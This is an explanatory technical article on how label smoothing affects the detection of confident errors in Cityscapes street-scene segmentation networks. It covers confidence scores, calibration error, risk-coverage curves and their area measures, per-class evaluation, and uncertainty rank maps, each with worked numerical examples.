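# Overconfident errors in Cityscapes segmentation models, and what label smoothing does to them

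## What a segmentation network says about each pixel, and what catching its errors requires

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel of an image. A neural network does this by computing a probability for each class at each pixel and predicting the most probable class. If wrong predictions tend to have lower probabilities than correct ones, a driving system can also use these probabilities to set aside likely errors before acting on them. The literature calls this selective classification or misclassification detection, or more plainly, error detection. How well it works depends on both the network and the labels in its training data. Label smoothing, a common way of softening those labels, often makes networks slightly more accurate, but Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*,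 found that it makes them worse at error detection.

### Cityscapes

Part of their evidence comes from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes filmed from a moving car. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded it in 50 cities, mainly in Germany and some in neighbouring countries, during spring, summer and autumn (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). They avoided heavy rain and snow, and Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* lists only daytime scenes in good or medium weather. A network trained only on these images has had no examples of night or snowstorms.

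Annotators outlined every object in 5,000 of the images, which took more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control. Another 20,000 images have only rough outlines. The 5,000 comprise 2,975 training images, 500 validation images and 1,525 test images. Each city falls entirely within one of the three sets, so a validation score measures performance on streets in cities absent from the training set. The organisers withhold the test annotations, so anyone who wants to see exactly which pixels a model got wrong has to use the 500 validation images. Each image is 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, so a network makes about 2.1 million predictions per image.

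Of the 30 annotated classes, 19 count in the evaluation: road, sidewalk, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign, traffic light, vegetation, terrain and sky. Everything else is "void", and void pixels are excluded from both training and scoring.

When Cordts and colleagues had two people annotate the same 30 Cityscapes images, the two agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% excluding void pixels. Some of a network's "errors" will therefore be pixels on which two careful humans would also differ. Others come from the labelling rules, which treat foreground objects as having no holes. Sky visible between the leaves of a tree is labelled as tree, and anything visible through a car window is labelled as car, so a network that outputs "sky" for a gap in a treetop is counted as wrong.

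### From logits to a decision

For each pixel the last layer of the network produces $K$ raw scores called logits, one per class; on Cityscapes $K = 19$. The softmax function turns the logits $v_1, \dots, v_K$ into probabilities that are positive and add up to 1:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{v_i}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Suppose that at a pixel near a kerb the logit for road is 6, the logit for sidewalk is 4, and the other 17 are 0. The exponentials are about 403, 55 and 1, and they sum to about 475 over all 19 classes. Dividing by that sum gives road a probability of 0.85, sidewalk 0.11 and each remaining class 0.002, so the network predicts road.

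The highest of these probabilities, here 0.85, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It serves as the network's confidence in its own prediction. Turning it round gives an uncertainty score, a single number per pixel that should be higher where the prediction is more likely to be wrong:

$$U(x) = -\max_k \pi_k(x)$$

To detect errors, the system then needs only a threshold $\tau$. It accepts the prediction if $U(x) \le \tau$ and rejects it otherwise. With $\tau = -0.9$, it accepts only predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9, so it would reject the kerb pixel. Requiring a higher MSP usually lowers the error rate among accepted predictions (the risk), but it also lowers the share of predictions accepted (the coverage). Other scores can replace the MSP, but Xia and colleagues focus on it because it is the usual default and has performed well against the alternatives in earlier comparisons.

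### Hard labels and smoothed labels

Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards a target for each pixel. With hard labels the target puts probability 1 on the annotated class and 0 on all the others. The usual measure of the distance from the target is the cross-entropy,

$$\ell = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log \pi_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the target probability of class $k$. With hard labels every term but one vanishes and the loss is simply $-\log \pi_y$, with $y$ the annotated class. If the kerb pixel really is road, its loss is 0.16. If it is sidewalk, the loss is 2.16, and the next training step will push the sidewalk logit up and the road logit down.

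With a hard label, the softmax probability of the annotated class approaches its target of 1 only as the gap between that class's logit and the others grows without bound, so training keeps widening the gap even on pixels the network already gets right. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy et al., 2015), which proposed label smoothing, describes two dangers in this. The network may overfit, because full confidence on the training examples does not guarantee correct predictions on new ones. Very large gaps between logits also make it hard for the network to adapt, because the gradient that would have to close them is bounded.

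Their remedy takes a share $\alpha$ of the target probability away from the annotated class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$q_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\, q_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

For Cityscapes with $\alpha = 0.2$, each of the 18 wrong classes gets the even share, $0.2/19 \approx 0.0105$, and the annotated class gets $0.8 + 0.0105 \approx 0.81$. Finite logits can now match the target exactly. The ratio between 0.81 and 0.0105 is 77, so the loss is lowest when the annotated class's logit is $\log 77 \approx 4.3$ above every other logit, and a wider gap increases the loss.

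The smoothed loss is also a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, one with the hard label, weighted by $1-\alpha$, and one with a uniform distribution, weighted by $\alpha$. The second term grows as the prediction becomes more confident, and it applies in the same way to every training pixel, easy or hard.

People adopted smoothing because it takes no extra effort and tends to improve accuracy a little. Szegedy and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and reported that it cut error by about 0.2 percentage points. The gain is not dependable, though. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained three image classifiers with and without smoothing, which raised accuracy from 72.1% to 72.7% on one and left it practically unchanged on the other two. Their stronger argument for smoothing was that it improves calibration.

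### Two meanings of overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with how often it is right. In the example Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. To measure the departure from this, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

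$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Modern networks trained on hard labels are usually overconfident by this measure. For example, a 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.5%.

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. $T$ is usually chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on labelled data kept out of training, and no choice of $T$ changes the predicted class (Mattei and Loureiro, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, 2026).

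Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3%. Label smoothing can do nearly as well without the extra step. For a smaller CIFAR-100 network, Müller and colleagues measured an ECE of 15.0% with hard labels, 2.1% after temperature scaling and 2.4% with smoothing at $\alpha = 0.05$. On ImageNet the three figures were 7.1%, 2.2% and 3.5%, though they had not tuned $\alpha$ much there.

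The accept-or-reject rule compares each pixel's score with a threshold that the system's designer can set anywhere, so only the order of the scores affects whether the network's errors can be caught. Xia and colleagues therefore call a wrong prediction overconfident if it ranks among the model's more certain ones, whatever its absolute probability. For example, a wrong pixel with an MSP of 0.6 is overconfident if most correct pixels have an MSP of 0.5, but one with 0.95 is not if nearly all correct pixels have 0.999.

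A network can be badly calibrated and still separate its correct pixels from its wrong ones perfectly. Suppose a network gives every correct pixel a higher MSP than every wrong one, and raise each MSP to the 1,000th power, as Xia and colleagues do to make this point. A confidence of 0.999 becomes 0.37, and 0.99 becomes 0.00004. These numbers are absurd as probabilities, and the ECE will be very high. But the transform preserves the order of the MSPs, so every correct pixel still ranks above every wrong one. A designer who moves the threshold from 0.99 to 0.00004 accepts the same pixels as before.

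For the opposite case, suppose a network gives 1,000 pixels an MSP of 0.9 each. It labels all 750 pixels on open road correctly, but only 150 of the 250 along a kerb. In total, 900 of the 1,000 are correct, which matches the MSP of 0.9, so the ECE is zero. But because every pixel has the same score, no threshold can reject the kerb pixels and keep the road pixels.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) splits the squared error of a confidence score into three parts: noise in the outcomes, differences in correctness that the score hides, and miscalibration. The paper is about language models, but its algebra holds for any classifier. For the 1,000 pixels, the parts are 0.06, 0.03 and 0. The 0.06 would remain even if we knew which pixels were kerb, because the model is right on only 60% of them. The 0.03 comes from giving kerb and road pixels the same score, and it is the part that error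 detection would need to recover. Recalibration that uses only the old score cannot recover it because, as *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) explains, this can repair miscalibration but cannot restore information the score has lost.

Calibration limits how badly a confidence score can rank pixels. If pixels at 0.9 are right 90% of the time and pixels at 0.8 are right 80% of the time, the two groups are in the correct order, and the score can fail only by giving unlike pixels the same confidence. A low measured ECE guarantees less, because ECE uses only bin averages. Swapping the confidences of a correct and a wrong pixel in the same bin doesn't change it. With 15 equal-width bins, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1, which leaves room for a lot of bad ordering.

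Calibration at each pixel separately would guarantee a good ranking. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) prove that if the MSP equals the true chance of being correct for every input, no other score can give a lower error rate at the same coverage. The same holds for any score that orders the inputs in the same way. A network that fitted its smoothed targets exactly would preserve this order, since $(1-\alpha)p + \alpha/K$ rises whenever $p$ does. So the damage that smoothing does to the ranking must come from pixels where the fit is imperfect.

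Temperature scaling needs a caveat here, because it looks like a monotone transform and, with more than two classes, is not one. It keeps the order of the classes within a pixel but can change the order of the MSPs between pixels. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three classes:

| Logits | MSP at $T = 1$ | MSP at $T = 3$ |
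|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input is more certain than the second at $T = 1$ but less certain at $T = 3$. Once two inputs swap order at some temperature, they stay swapped beyond it unless they swap again. Rabanser and Papernot's argument that such swaps hardly matter, because they happen only at isolated temperatures, is therefore not quite convincing. Their measurements on CIFAR-100 support the claim better, since temperature scaling improved the ECE of three networks and left the quality of their ranking largely unchanged. A segmentation network calibrated this way still needs its error detection measured separately.

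### What a car can do with an uncertain pixel

A vehicle can respond in several ways to a region it has flagged as uncertain. Guo and colleagues give the example of a car whose network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstruction ahead, and which should then rely more on its other sensors for braking. The car could also slow down or ask the driver to take over. A wrong prediction that passes the threshold triggers none of these responses, because the rest of the system handles it like a correct one.

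Xia and colleagues show a Cityscapes scene in which two networks, one trained with hard labels and one with label smoothing, both label part of a sidewalk as road. The error ranks as much more uncertain in the network trained with hard labels, so an uncertainty threshold could catch it there.

A stricter threshold does not compensate well for a poor ranking. Suppose the mislabelled sidewalk ranks as more certain than 60% of the pixels in the image. To reject it, the system must also reject everything less certain, which is more than 1.2 million of the 2.1 million pixels, most of them probably correct. Flagging over half of every image as doubtful would either slow the car to a crawl or make the warning useless. A monotone rescaling of the probabilities would not reduce the number of pixels rejected, because it preserves their ranking.

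## Measuring whether uncertainty picks out the wrong pixels

We can test how well a network's uncertainty picks out its errors by computing an uncertainty score for every labelled pixel and sorting the pixels from most to least certain. We then calculate the error rate among the most certain 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. This shows how many pixels a system could accept at the error rate it can tolerate. Only the order of the pixels matters, so we can compare scores with different scales.

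### Choosing a score

Xia and colleagues compare the MSP with three other scores, each computed from a single pixel's logits $v_k$ or probabilities $\pi_k$. The last column gives their values for the kerb pixel from the previous section, which has logits of 6 for road, 4 for sidewalk and 0 for the other 17 classes.

| Score | Formula | Kerb pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the MSP | $-\max_k \pi_k$ | −0.85 |
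| Entropy | $-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$ | 0.61 |
| DOCTOR | $-\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k^2}$ | −0.86 |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_k e^{v_k}$ | −6.16 |

Entropy and DOCTOR depend on how the probability spreads over the classes the network did not predict, while the MSP doesn't. Suppose two pixels both have a probability of 0.6 for road. At one of them the remaining 0.4 is all on sidewalk, and at the other it is spread evenly over the other 18 classes. The MSPs are equal, but the entropies are 0.67 and 1.83. If the probabilities are right, "road" is wrong 40% of the time at both pixels, so an error detector should score them equally, as the MSP does.

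The same reasoning explains Heng and Soh's result from the previous section, that the MSP would be the best possible score if the network output the true class probabilities. The chance that a prediction $\hat{y}$ is wrong would then be $r(x) = 1 - p(\hat{y} \mid x)$, and the expected risk at a given coverage would be the average of $r$ over the accepted pixels. If some accepted pixel had a higher $r$ than some rejected one, swapping the two would lower the risk and leave the coverage unchanged. The best rule is therefore to accept the pixels with the lowest $r$. For a network that always predicts the most probable class, these are the pixels with the highest MSP. This holds even if neighbouring pixels are not independent, because the expected number of errors is still the sum of the individual chances of error.

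In *Soft Dice Confidence*, Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024) credit the original proof to C. K. Chow, who published on the problem between 1957 and 1970. They use the term "plug-in approach" for replacing the unknown true probabilities with the softmax probabilities. The proof doesn't cover this replacement, so we have to measure how well the MSP works on a real network.

Energy comes from a different task, detecting inputs unlike the training data. Adding 10 to every logit of the kerb pixel would change its energy from −6.16 to −16.16 without changing its probabilities, and therefore its prediction or training loss. Energy therefore depends partly on an offset that the loss does not constrain. In Xia and colleagues' tests, energy was much worse than the MSP at detecting errors, while entropy and DOCTOR were only slightly worse. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic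 Segmentation*, found no significant difference between the MSP and entropy.

Rounding can distort any of the softmax scores. In single precision, the MSP rounds to exactly 1 when the largest logit exceeds all the others by about 17 or more, so pixels that should rank differently become tied. Xia and colleagues compute their scores in double precision to limit such errors.

### The risk-coverage curve

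Sort the $N$ labelled pixels from most to least certain, leaving out void pixels, and let $e_j$ be 1 if the pixel in place $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Accepting the first $k$ pixels gives a coverage of $k/N$ and a risk of

$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j .$$

Plotting $R_k$ against $k/N$ gives the risk-coverage curve. Its right-hand end, at 100% coverage, is the ordinary error rate.

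Suppose two models each rank ten pixels. Model A has errors in places 8 and 10, and model B has one error, in place 2.

| Coverage | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 0% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% |

B is more accurate than A, with an error rate of 10% against 20%. But if a system accepts half the pixels, none of the accepted pixels are wrong with A, while a fifth are wrong with B. If the system can tolerate errors in 5% of the pixels it accepts, it can accept 70% of all pixels with A but only 10% with B.

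Coverage at a fixed risk is easy to explain to whoever has to set the limit, but it can change abruptly with that limit. At a limit of 10%, B has full coverage and A still has 70%, so the order of the two models reverses. At 9%, B's coverage falls back to 10%. The limit also has to be below the network's overall error rate to be useful. If a network mislabels 4% of all pixels, its coverage at 5% risk is 100% even with a random ranking.

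The area under the curve (AURC) avoids choosing a limit. *Semantic Prism* (2026), which evaluates segmentation networks with 19 classes, computes it as the mean of the risks at all coverages:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

The ten risks add up to 0.436 for A, so its AURC is about 0.044. For B they add up to 1.93, so its AURC is 0.193. Lower is better, so A is clearly ahead by this measure.

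### How much one confident error should count

An error at the $i$-th most certain pixel raises the risk at every coverage from $i/N$ upwards, so it adds $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=i}^{N} \frac{1}{k}$ to the AURC. With ten pixels, an error adds 0.29 at the most certain pixel and 0.01 at the least certain. In a full Cityscapes image of 2.1 million pixels, an error at the most certain pixel adds about 22 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

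Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all $N$ pixels instead of the $k$ accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve, which they call AUGRC, is the average risk that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. An error ranked first then counts about twice as much as one ranked in the middle. In the ten-pixel example, the AUGRC is 0.04 for A and 0.09 for B, so the gap between the models narrows but A still does better.

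The two measures can also disagree about which ranking is better. Suppose two rankings each order ten pixels from most to least certain, with errors in places 1 and 10 in the first and places 4 and 5 in the second. Each ranking has 16 pairs of a wrong and a correct pixel. The wrong pixel is the less certain of the two in 8 pairs in the first ranking and 6 in the second. The first ranking is therefore better by this count, and it is also better by AUGRC, at 0.11 against 0.13, where lower is better. But the second is better by AURC, at 0.19 against 0.30, where lower is also better. This happens in practice too. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the order of the methods on five of them.

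AURC's heavier weighting can be justified for a system that has to catch overconfident errors, since no threshold can reject the most certain pixel and still accept others. But a few pixels can then decide the result, and some of them may be annotation mistakes. In *On the Calibration of Uncertainty Estimation in LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation*, Dreissig, Piewak and Boedecker (2023) search for confident errors in laser scans to find bad labels. They found, among others, an advertising poster labelled as a traffic sign and a gate labelled as vegetation. The most certain errors are worth inspecting before attributing them to the network, as is the whole curve before relying on its area.

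### Taking accuracy out of the comparison

AURC and AUGRC both depend on how many errors a network makes and how well it ranks them. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for detecting errors measures the ranking alone. It is the share of pairs of one wrong and one correct pixel in which the wrong pixel is less certain. The AUROC is 0.94 for A and 0.11 for B, and a random ranking would give about 0.5.

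A network that mislabels half its pixels still has an AUROC of 1 if every wrong pixel is rated more uncertain than every correct one. *SegWithU* (2026), a study of medical segmentation, reports a similar case on heart scans. Of the six established methods it compared, averaging predictions over altered copies of the input had the highest AUROC, 0.983, slightly above the 0.981 of an ensemble of separately trained networks. But its segmentations were much less accurate, and its AURC was more than three times the ensemble's.

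The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) removes accuracy in another way. de Jorge and colleagues use it because curves of accuracy against rejection favour networks that are more accurate to begin with. It gives the position of the model's curve between a random ranking and an oracle that puts every error last. In terms of AURC:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}$$

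A random ranking has the same expected risk at every coverage, so its AURC equals the error rate. A has an error rate of 0.2 and an oracle AURC of 0.031, which gives a PRR of 93%. B has an error rate of 0.1 and an oracle AURC of 0.01, and its PRR is −103%. A negative PRR means that rejecting pixels at random would work better than rejecting them by the system's uncertainty.

Rabanser and Papernot use the same oracle but keep the plain difference between the curves. Integrating this difference over all coverages gives the excess AURC, which is 0.013 for A and 0.183 for B. Traub and colleagues cite earlier work showing that subtracting the oracle's area only partly removes the effect of accuracy.

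We should not expect a real network to match the oracle on either measure, because the oracle is given which predictions are wrong. At a kerb where the image fits "road" and "sidewalk" equally well, no score computed from the image can provide that information. Rabanser and Papernot count this noise as a separate part of the gap between the network and the oracle, which better ranking cannot close.

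### Calibration error

The choice of bins has little effect on the expected calibration error (ECE). De Jorge and colleagues got almost identical results with bins of equal width, bins with equal numbers of pixels, and a measure without bins.

Averaging over different kinds of pixels is a bigger problem. In the previous section's example of road and kerb pixels, the ECE was zero even though the ranking was useless, because underconfidence on open road cancelled overconfidence at the kerb. De Jorge and colleagues use this kind of cancellation to prove that recalibrating two groups of images separately can lower each group's ECE but raise the ECE of the two combined.

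### Certain and accurate, uncertain and wrong

Many segmentation papers report a pair of conditional probabilities that Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, introduced and tested on Cityscapes. They fix one uncertainty threshold and count four kinds of prediction: accurate and certain ($n_{ac}$), accurate and uncertain ($n_{au}$), inaccurate and certain ($n_{ic}$), and inaccurate and uncertain ($n_{iu}$). Then

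$$p(\text{accurate} \mid \text{certain}) = \frac{n_{ac}}{n_{ac}+n_{ic}}, \qquad p(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{inaccurate}) = \frac{n_{iu}}{n_{ic}+n_{iu}} .$$

The left-hand measure is one minus the risk at that threshold, and the right-hand measure is the share of all errors that the threshold marks as uncertain. That share is easy to confuse with the share of uncertain pixels that are wrong, which is usually much lower.

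The results depend on the threshold. Mukhoti and Gal suggest using the average uncertainty over a validation set, or a point between its lowest and highest values. *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf and Ulrich, 2026) uses the median entropy of each image, so half the pixels in every image count as certain. With this threshold, A scores 100% on both measures in the ten-pixel example. B scores 80% for accuracy among certain pixels and 0% for errors caught.

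With a median threshold, a high $p(\text{accurate} \mid \text{certain})$ may mean very little. If a network mislabels 5% of the pixels in an image, the value cannot fall below 90%, even if every error is in the certain half. The share of errors in the uncertain half is more informative, though it treats an error at the most uncertain pixel the same as one just above the median uncertainty. Using a separate median for each image also hides changes that affect the whole image. In dense fog, a network may become less certain everywhere, as it should, but half its pixels will still count as certain.

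Some papers merge the four counts into one number, PAvPU (patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty), which is the share of predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. *Segmentation Re-thinking Uncertainty Estimation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) computes it with the uncertainty threshold at the median, so half of the predictions count as uncertain. With this threshold, a network that makes more errors can get a better score. A network with a 5% error rate and a perfect ranking scores only 55%, because 45% of its predictions are correct but fall in the uncertain half, while one with a 20% error rate and a perfect ranking scores 70%.

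The Reliable Segmentation Score, from *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025), combines accuracy, calibration and uncertainty quality. Landgraf and Ulrich calculate it as the harmonic mean of the mean intersection over union (mIoU), 1 − ECE and the two conditional probabilities. The mIoU is the standard accuracy measure for segmentation. For each class, the intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them does, and the mIoU is the average over the classes. A harmonic mean drops sharply if any component is close to zero, but 1 − ECE is usually close to one and has little effect on it. With an mIoU of 0.74 and conditional probabilities of 0.91 and 0.73, doubling the ECE from 0.03 to 0.06 lowers the combined score by less than 0.01. The separate numbers are more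 useful for finding out what went wrong.

### Two million pixels are not two million tests

Most of these measures come from ordinary classification, where each image gets one prediction and we can treat the images as independent. The pixels of a street scene are not independent, because a network that mistakes a strip of sidewalk for road gets thousands of adjacent pixels wrong at once.

Errors on pixels in the same image are correlated, which makes the usual error bars far too narrow. Rabanser and Papernot's bound on sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent test points. Xia and colleagues evaluate 5,000 pixels in each of 400 Cityscapes images, or 2 million pixels. If these pixels were independent, an error rate of 5% would have a standard error of 0.015 percentage points. If all the pixels in an image were right or wrong together, the standard error would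 be 1.1 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two, and the practical way to estimate it is to draw whole images at random with replacement, recompute the curve each time and measure how much it varies.

Because of the clustering, Mukhoti and Gal score square patches instead of pixels. A patch is accurate if enough of its pixels are correct, and uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds the threshold. This is closer to what a car needs, because an uncertain region matters more to its planner than an uncertain pixel, but the choice of patch size and accuracy threshold can also change the result.

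Borges and colleagues object to rejecting individual pixels. In medical imaging, a specialist who has to fill in the rejected pixels must look at the entire image anyway, so they prefer to accept or reject whole images. This objection is weaker for driving, because a car that discards a whole frame over one doubtful kerb also loses the road and the vehicles that the network labelled correctly.

Evaluating every pixel of every image takes a lot of computation and adds little, because neighbouring pixels are so alike. de Jorge and colleagues varied the number of randomly chosen pixels per image, found that the calibration measures were stable from about 10,000 upwards, and used 20,000. Xia and colleagues used only 5,000, but they measured risk rather than ECE and could average over 400 images. Their sample is smallest at the left-hand end of the curve. At 1% coverage, 20,000 of the 2 million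 sampled pixels remain, so a risk of 0.1% corresponds to only 20 errors.

Xia and colleagues also use the same pixel positions for every model they compare. Otherwise one model might look worse only because more of its pixels came from object edges, where labels are harder to predict. They take the predictions before the final interpolation, which enlarges the network's coarser output to the size of the image. This avoids counting interpolated values as separate predictions, though the error rates may differ slightly from those at full resolution.

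### Rare classes

Road and buildings take up far more of a street scene than people and cyclists do, so they count for far more in an average over pixels. If people cover 1% of the labelled pixels and the network mislabels a third of those pixels, the errors add only 0.33 percentage points to the overall error rate, and a slight improvement on road could cancel them out. ECE has the same weakness, and Dreissig and colleagues note that it tends to make rare classes look better calibrated than they are.

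Their remedy is a separate sparsification curve for each class. They remove the most uncertain points step by step and recompute the intersection over union of, say, "person" on the rest. If the most uncertain points tend to be the wrong ones, the value should rise. They compare this curve with that of an oracle that removes points in the best possible order. The area between the two curves is the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE), and lower is better. For a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy on laser scans, the AUSE was 0.02 for road and 0.05 for car, but 2.90 for person and 2.60 for bicycle. The average over classes was 1.23, which is far from all four values.

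A network can get a perfect AUSE for a class it never labels correctly. This happened with bicyclists in the same network. Its intersection over union for that class was zero whichever points Dreissig and colleagues removed, and the oracle could do no better, so the AUSE was 0.00. When they gave rare classes more weight in training, the intersection over union for bicyclists rose to 0.55, but the AUSE also rose, to 1.88, which counts as worse. A per-class AUSE therefore needs to be read alongside the accuracy for that class.

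Changing the definition of risk can also give rare classes more influence. *U-SEG* (2026) measures quality by mIoU in its AURC for semantic segmentation, so its values cannot be compared with an AURC based on the share of wrong pixels. *Semantic Prism* keeps the pixel-based curve but defines a subset of 12 thin or rare classes, including pole, traffic sign, rider and bicycle.

To plot a risk-coverage curve for each class, we also have to decide which class an error belongs to. A sidewalk pixel predicted as road counts under "sidewalk" if we group by annotation and under "road" if we group by prediction. Grouping by annotation shows which parts of the street the network misses, while grouping by prediction shows how far a car can trust the label "road". Only the predicted classes are available once the car is driving. With either grouping, a rare class that covers 0.1% of an image gets only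 about five of 5,000 randomly sampled pixels, so its curve is better computed from all of its labelled pixels.

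## Drawing and reading a map of uncertainty ranks

A risk-coverage curve gives the error rate at each coverage but does not show where in the scene the errors are. A rank map adds the location by colouring each pixel according to its place in the order from most to least certain. Xia and colleagues use such maps to compare networks trained with hard and smoothed labels on the same Cityscapes scenes.

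### The procedure

1. Run the network on a labelled image and record the predicted class and the uncertainty score of each pixel, for example minus the MSP.
2. Leave out the void pixels, which have no correct answer.
3. Sort the remaining pixels by score and convert each score to a rank between 0 (most certain) and 1 (most uncertain).
4. Colour each pixel by its rank, with the same colour scale for every model.
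5. Compare the predictions with the annotation, and hide or dim the pixels that the network got right.

With $N$ pixels in the ranking and $U_i$ as the score of pixel $i$, its rank is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\#\{j: U_j < U_i\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{j: U_j = U_i\}\Bigr),$$

where # stands for the number of pixels that meet the condition.

The sorting has to include the correct pixels, even if the finished map hides them. Ranks computed among the wrong pixels alone would spread evenly from 0 to 1 for any network, including one whose uncertainty perfectly separates wrong pixels from correct ones.

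A wrong pixel with a rank of 0.3 is more certain than 70% of the pixels, so a system that rejects it must also reject that 70%. On Xia and colleagues' maps, such errors are close to bright yellow, the colour of the lowest ranks, and correct pixels are grey. Their appendix also has maps that show correct pixels in a dimmed colour. These maps are harder to scan for errors, but they let the reader compare an error with the correct road around it.

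That comparison matters because a pixel's rank also depends on all the other pixels. An error's rank can fall from 0.6 to 0.3 with no change in its MSP if enough correct pixels become less certain.

### Choices that change the picture

Pixels can be ranked within one image or across the whole evaluation set. Suppose a set has two images of equal size, one of a clear street and one of a cluttered street. In the clear image, 80% of the pixels have an MSP above 0.95, and in the cluttered one 10% do. A wrong pixel with an MSP of 0.95 has a rank of 0.80 in the clear image and 0.10 in the cluttered one. Ranked across both images, its rank is 0.45 in either case.

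A car with a fixed threshold would treat the pixel the same way in both streets, so the ranking over the whole set matches what the car does. Ranking within an image, like using a separate median for each image, hides how hard the image is as a whole, because every map has a tenth of its pixels in each tenth of the scale before dimming. Such a map still shows where in a single scene the network is least certain.

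The two million pixels that Xia and colleagues sampled for their curves would be enough to rank pixels over the whole validation set, without sorting all of the roughly one billion pixels in its 500 images. A pixel's rank on the map is then the share of sampled pixels with scores below its own, plus half the share with scores equal to it.

Ties mostly come from rounding. If 30% of the pixels have an MSP of exactly 1, the formula above gives all of them a rank of 0.15. A sorting routine that breaks ties by position would instead spread them from 0 at the top of the image to 0.30 at the bottom, and the result would look like a real gradient. Hard labels make such ties more likely, so ties may distort only one of the two maps in a comparison. Double precision removes most of them. Another solution is to rank by the log-odds of an error,

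$$\log\frac{1-\pi_{\hat y}}{\pi_{\hat y}} = \log \sum_{k \ne \hat y} e^{v_k - v_{\hat y}},$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. Computed from the right-hand side, this gives the same order as minus the MSP but does not round to a constant when the network is very certain.

The last choice is whether to rank before or after enlarging the network's output to the size of the image. Suppose one cell of the output has logits of 8 for road and 2 for sidewalk, its neighbour has 2 for road and 8 for sidewalk, and the other 17 logits are 0 in both. Each cell has an MSP of 0.99. Halfway between them, interpolation gives logits of 5 and 5 and an MSP of 0.47. Enlargement therefore creates strips of uncertain pixels along the edges of objects. These strips fill the uncertain end of the ranking, so everything else, including errors inside objects, ranks as slightly more certain.

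Ranking before enlargement avoids this but requires shrinking the annotation to the same grid, which can erase thin poles. If the car will act on the full-size output, ranking after enlargement is more suitable. All maps in a comparison need to be processed the same way.

Xia and colleagues do not state in the paper whether they ranked the pixels on their maps within one image or across many, how they treated ties, or whether they ranked before enlargement. They published the notebooks that generated the maps, so anyone reproducing them can find the settings there. A yellow patch on one of the maps marks an error that ranks as certain, but without those settings we cannot tell whether a threshold fixed for all images would accept it.

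### Why raw confidence maps mislead

A simpler display would colour each pixel by its MSP. This works for looking at one model but not for comparing two whose probabilities have different ranges. Suppose a network trained with hard labels and one trained with smoothed labels give three pixels these values:

| Pixel | MSP, hard labels | MSP, smoothed labels | Place in both rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
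| A | 0.999 | 0.81 | 1 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 2 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.79 | 3 |

If C is the wrong pixel, both networks can catch the error. The hard-label network gives C a confidence of 0.60, so C stands out on its raw map. The smoothed network gives C 0.79, which looks dangerously high for an error and has almost the same colour as A and B on its map, but a threshold between 0.79 and 0.80 still rejects C and keeps A and B.

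If A is wrong instead, the raw maps mislead in the other direction by making the smoothed network look more cautious, with a confidence of 0.81 at A against 0.999 for the other network. With either network, any confidence threshold that rejects A also rejects B and C. The ranks are the same for both networks in each case, as they should be.

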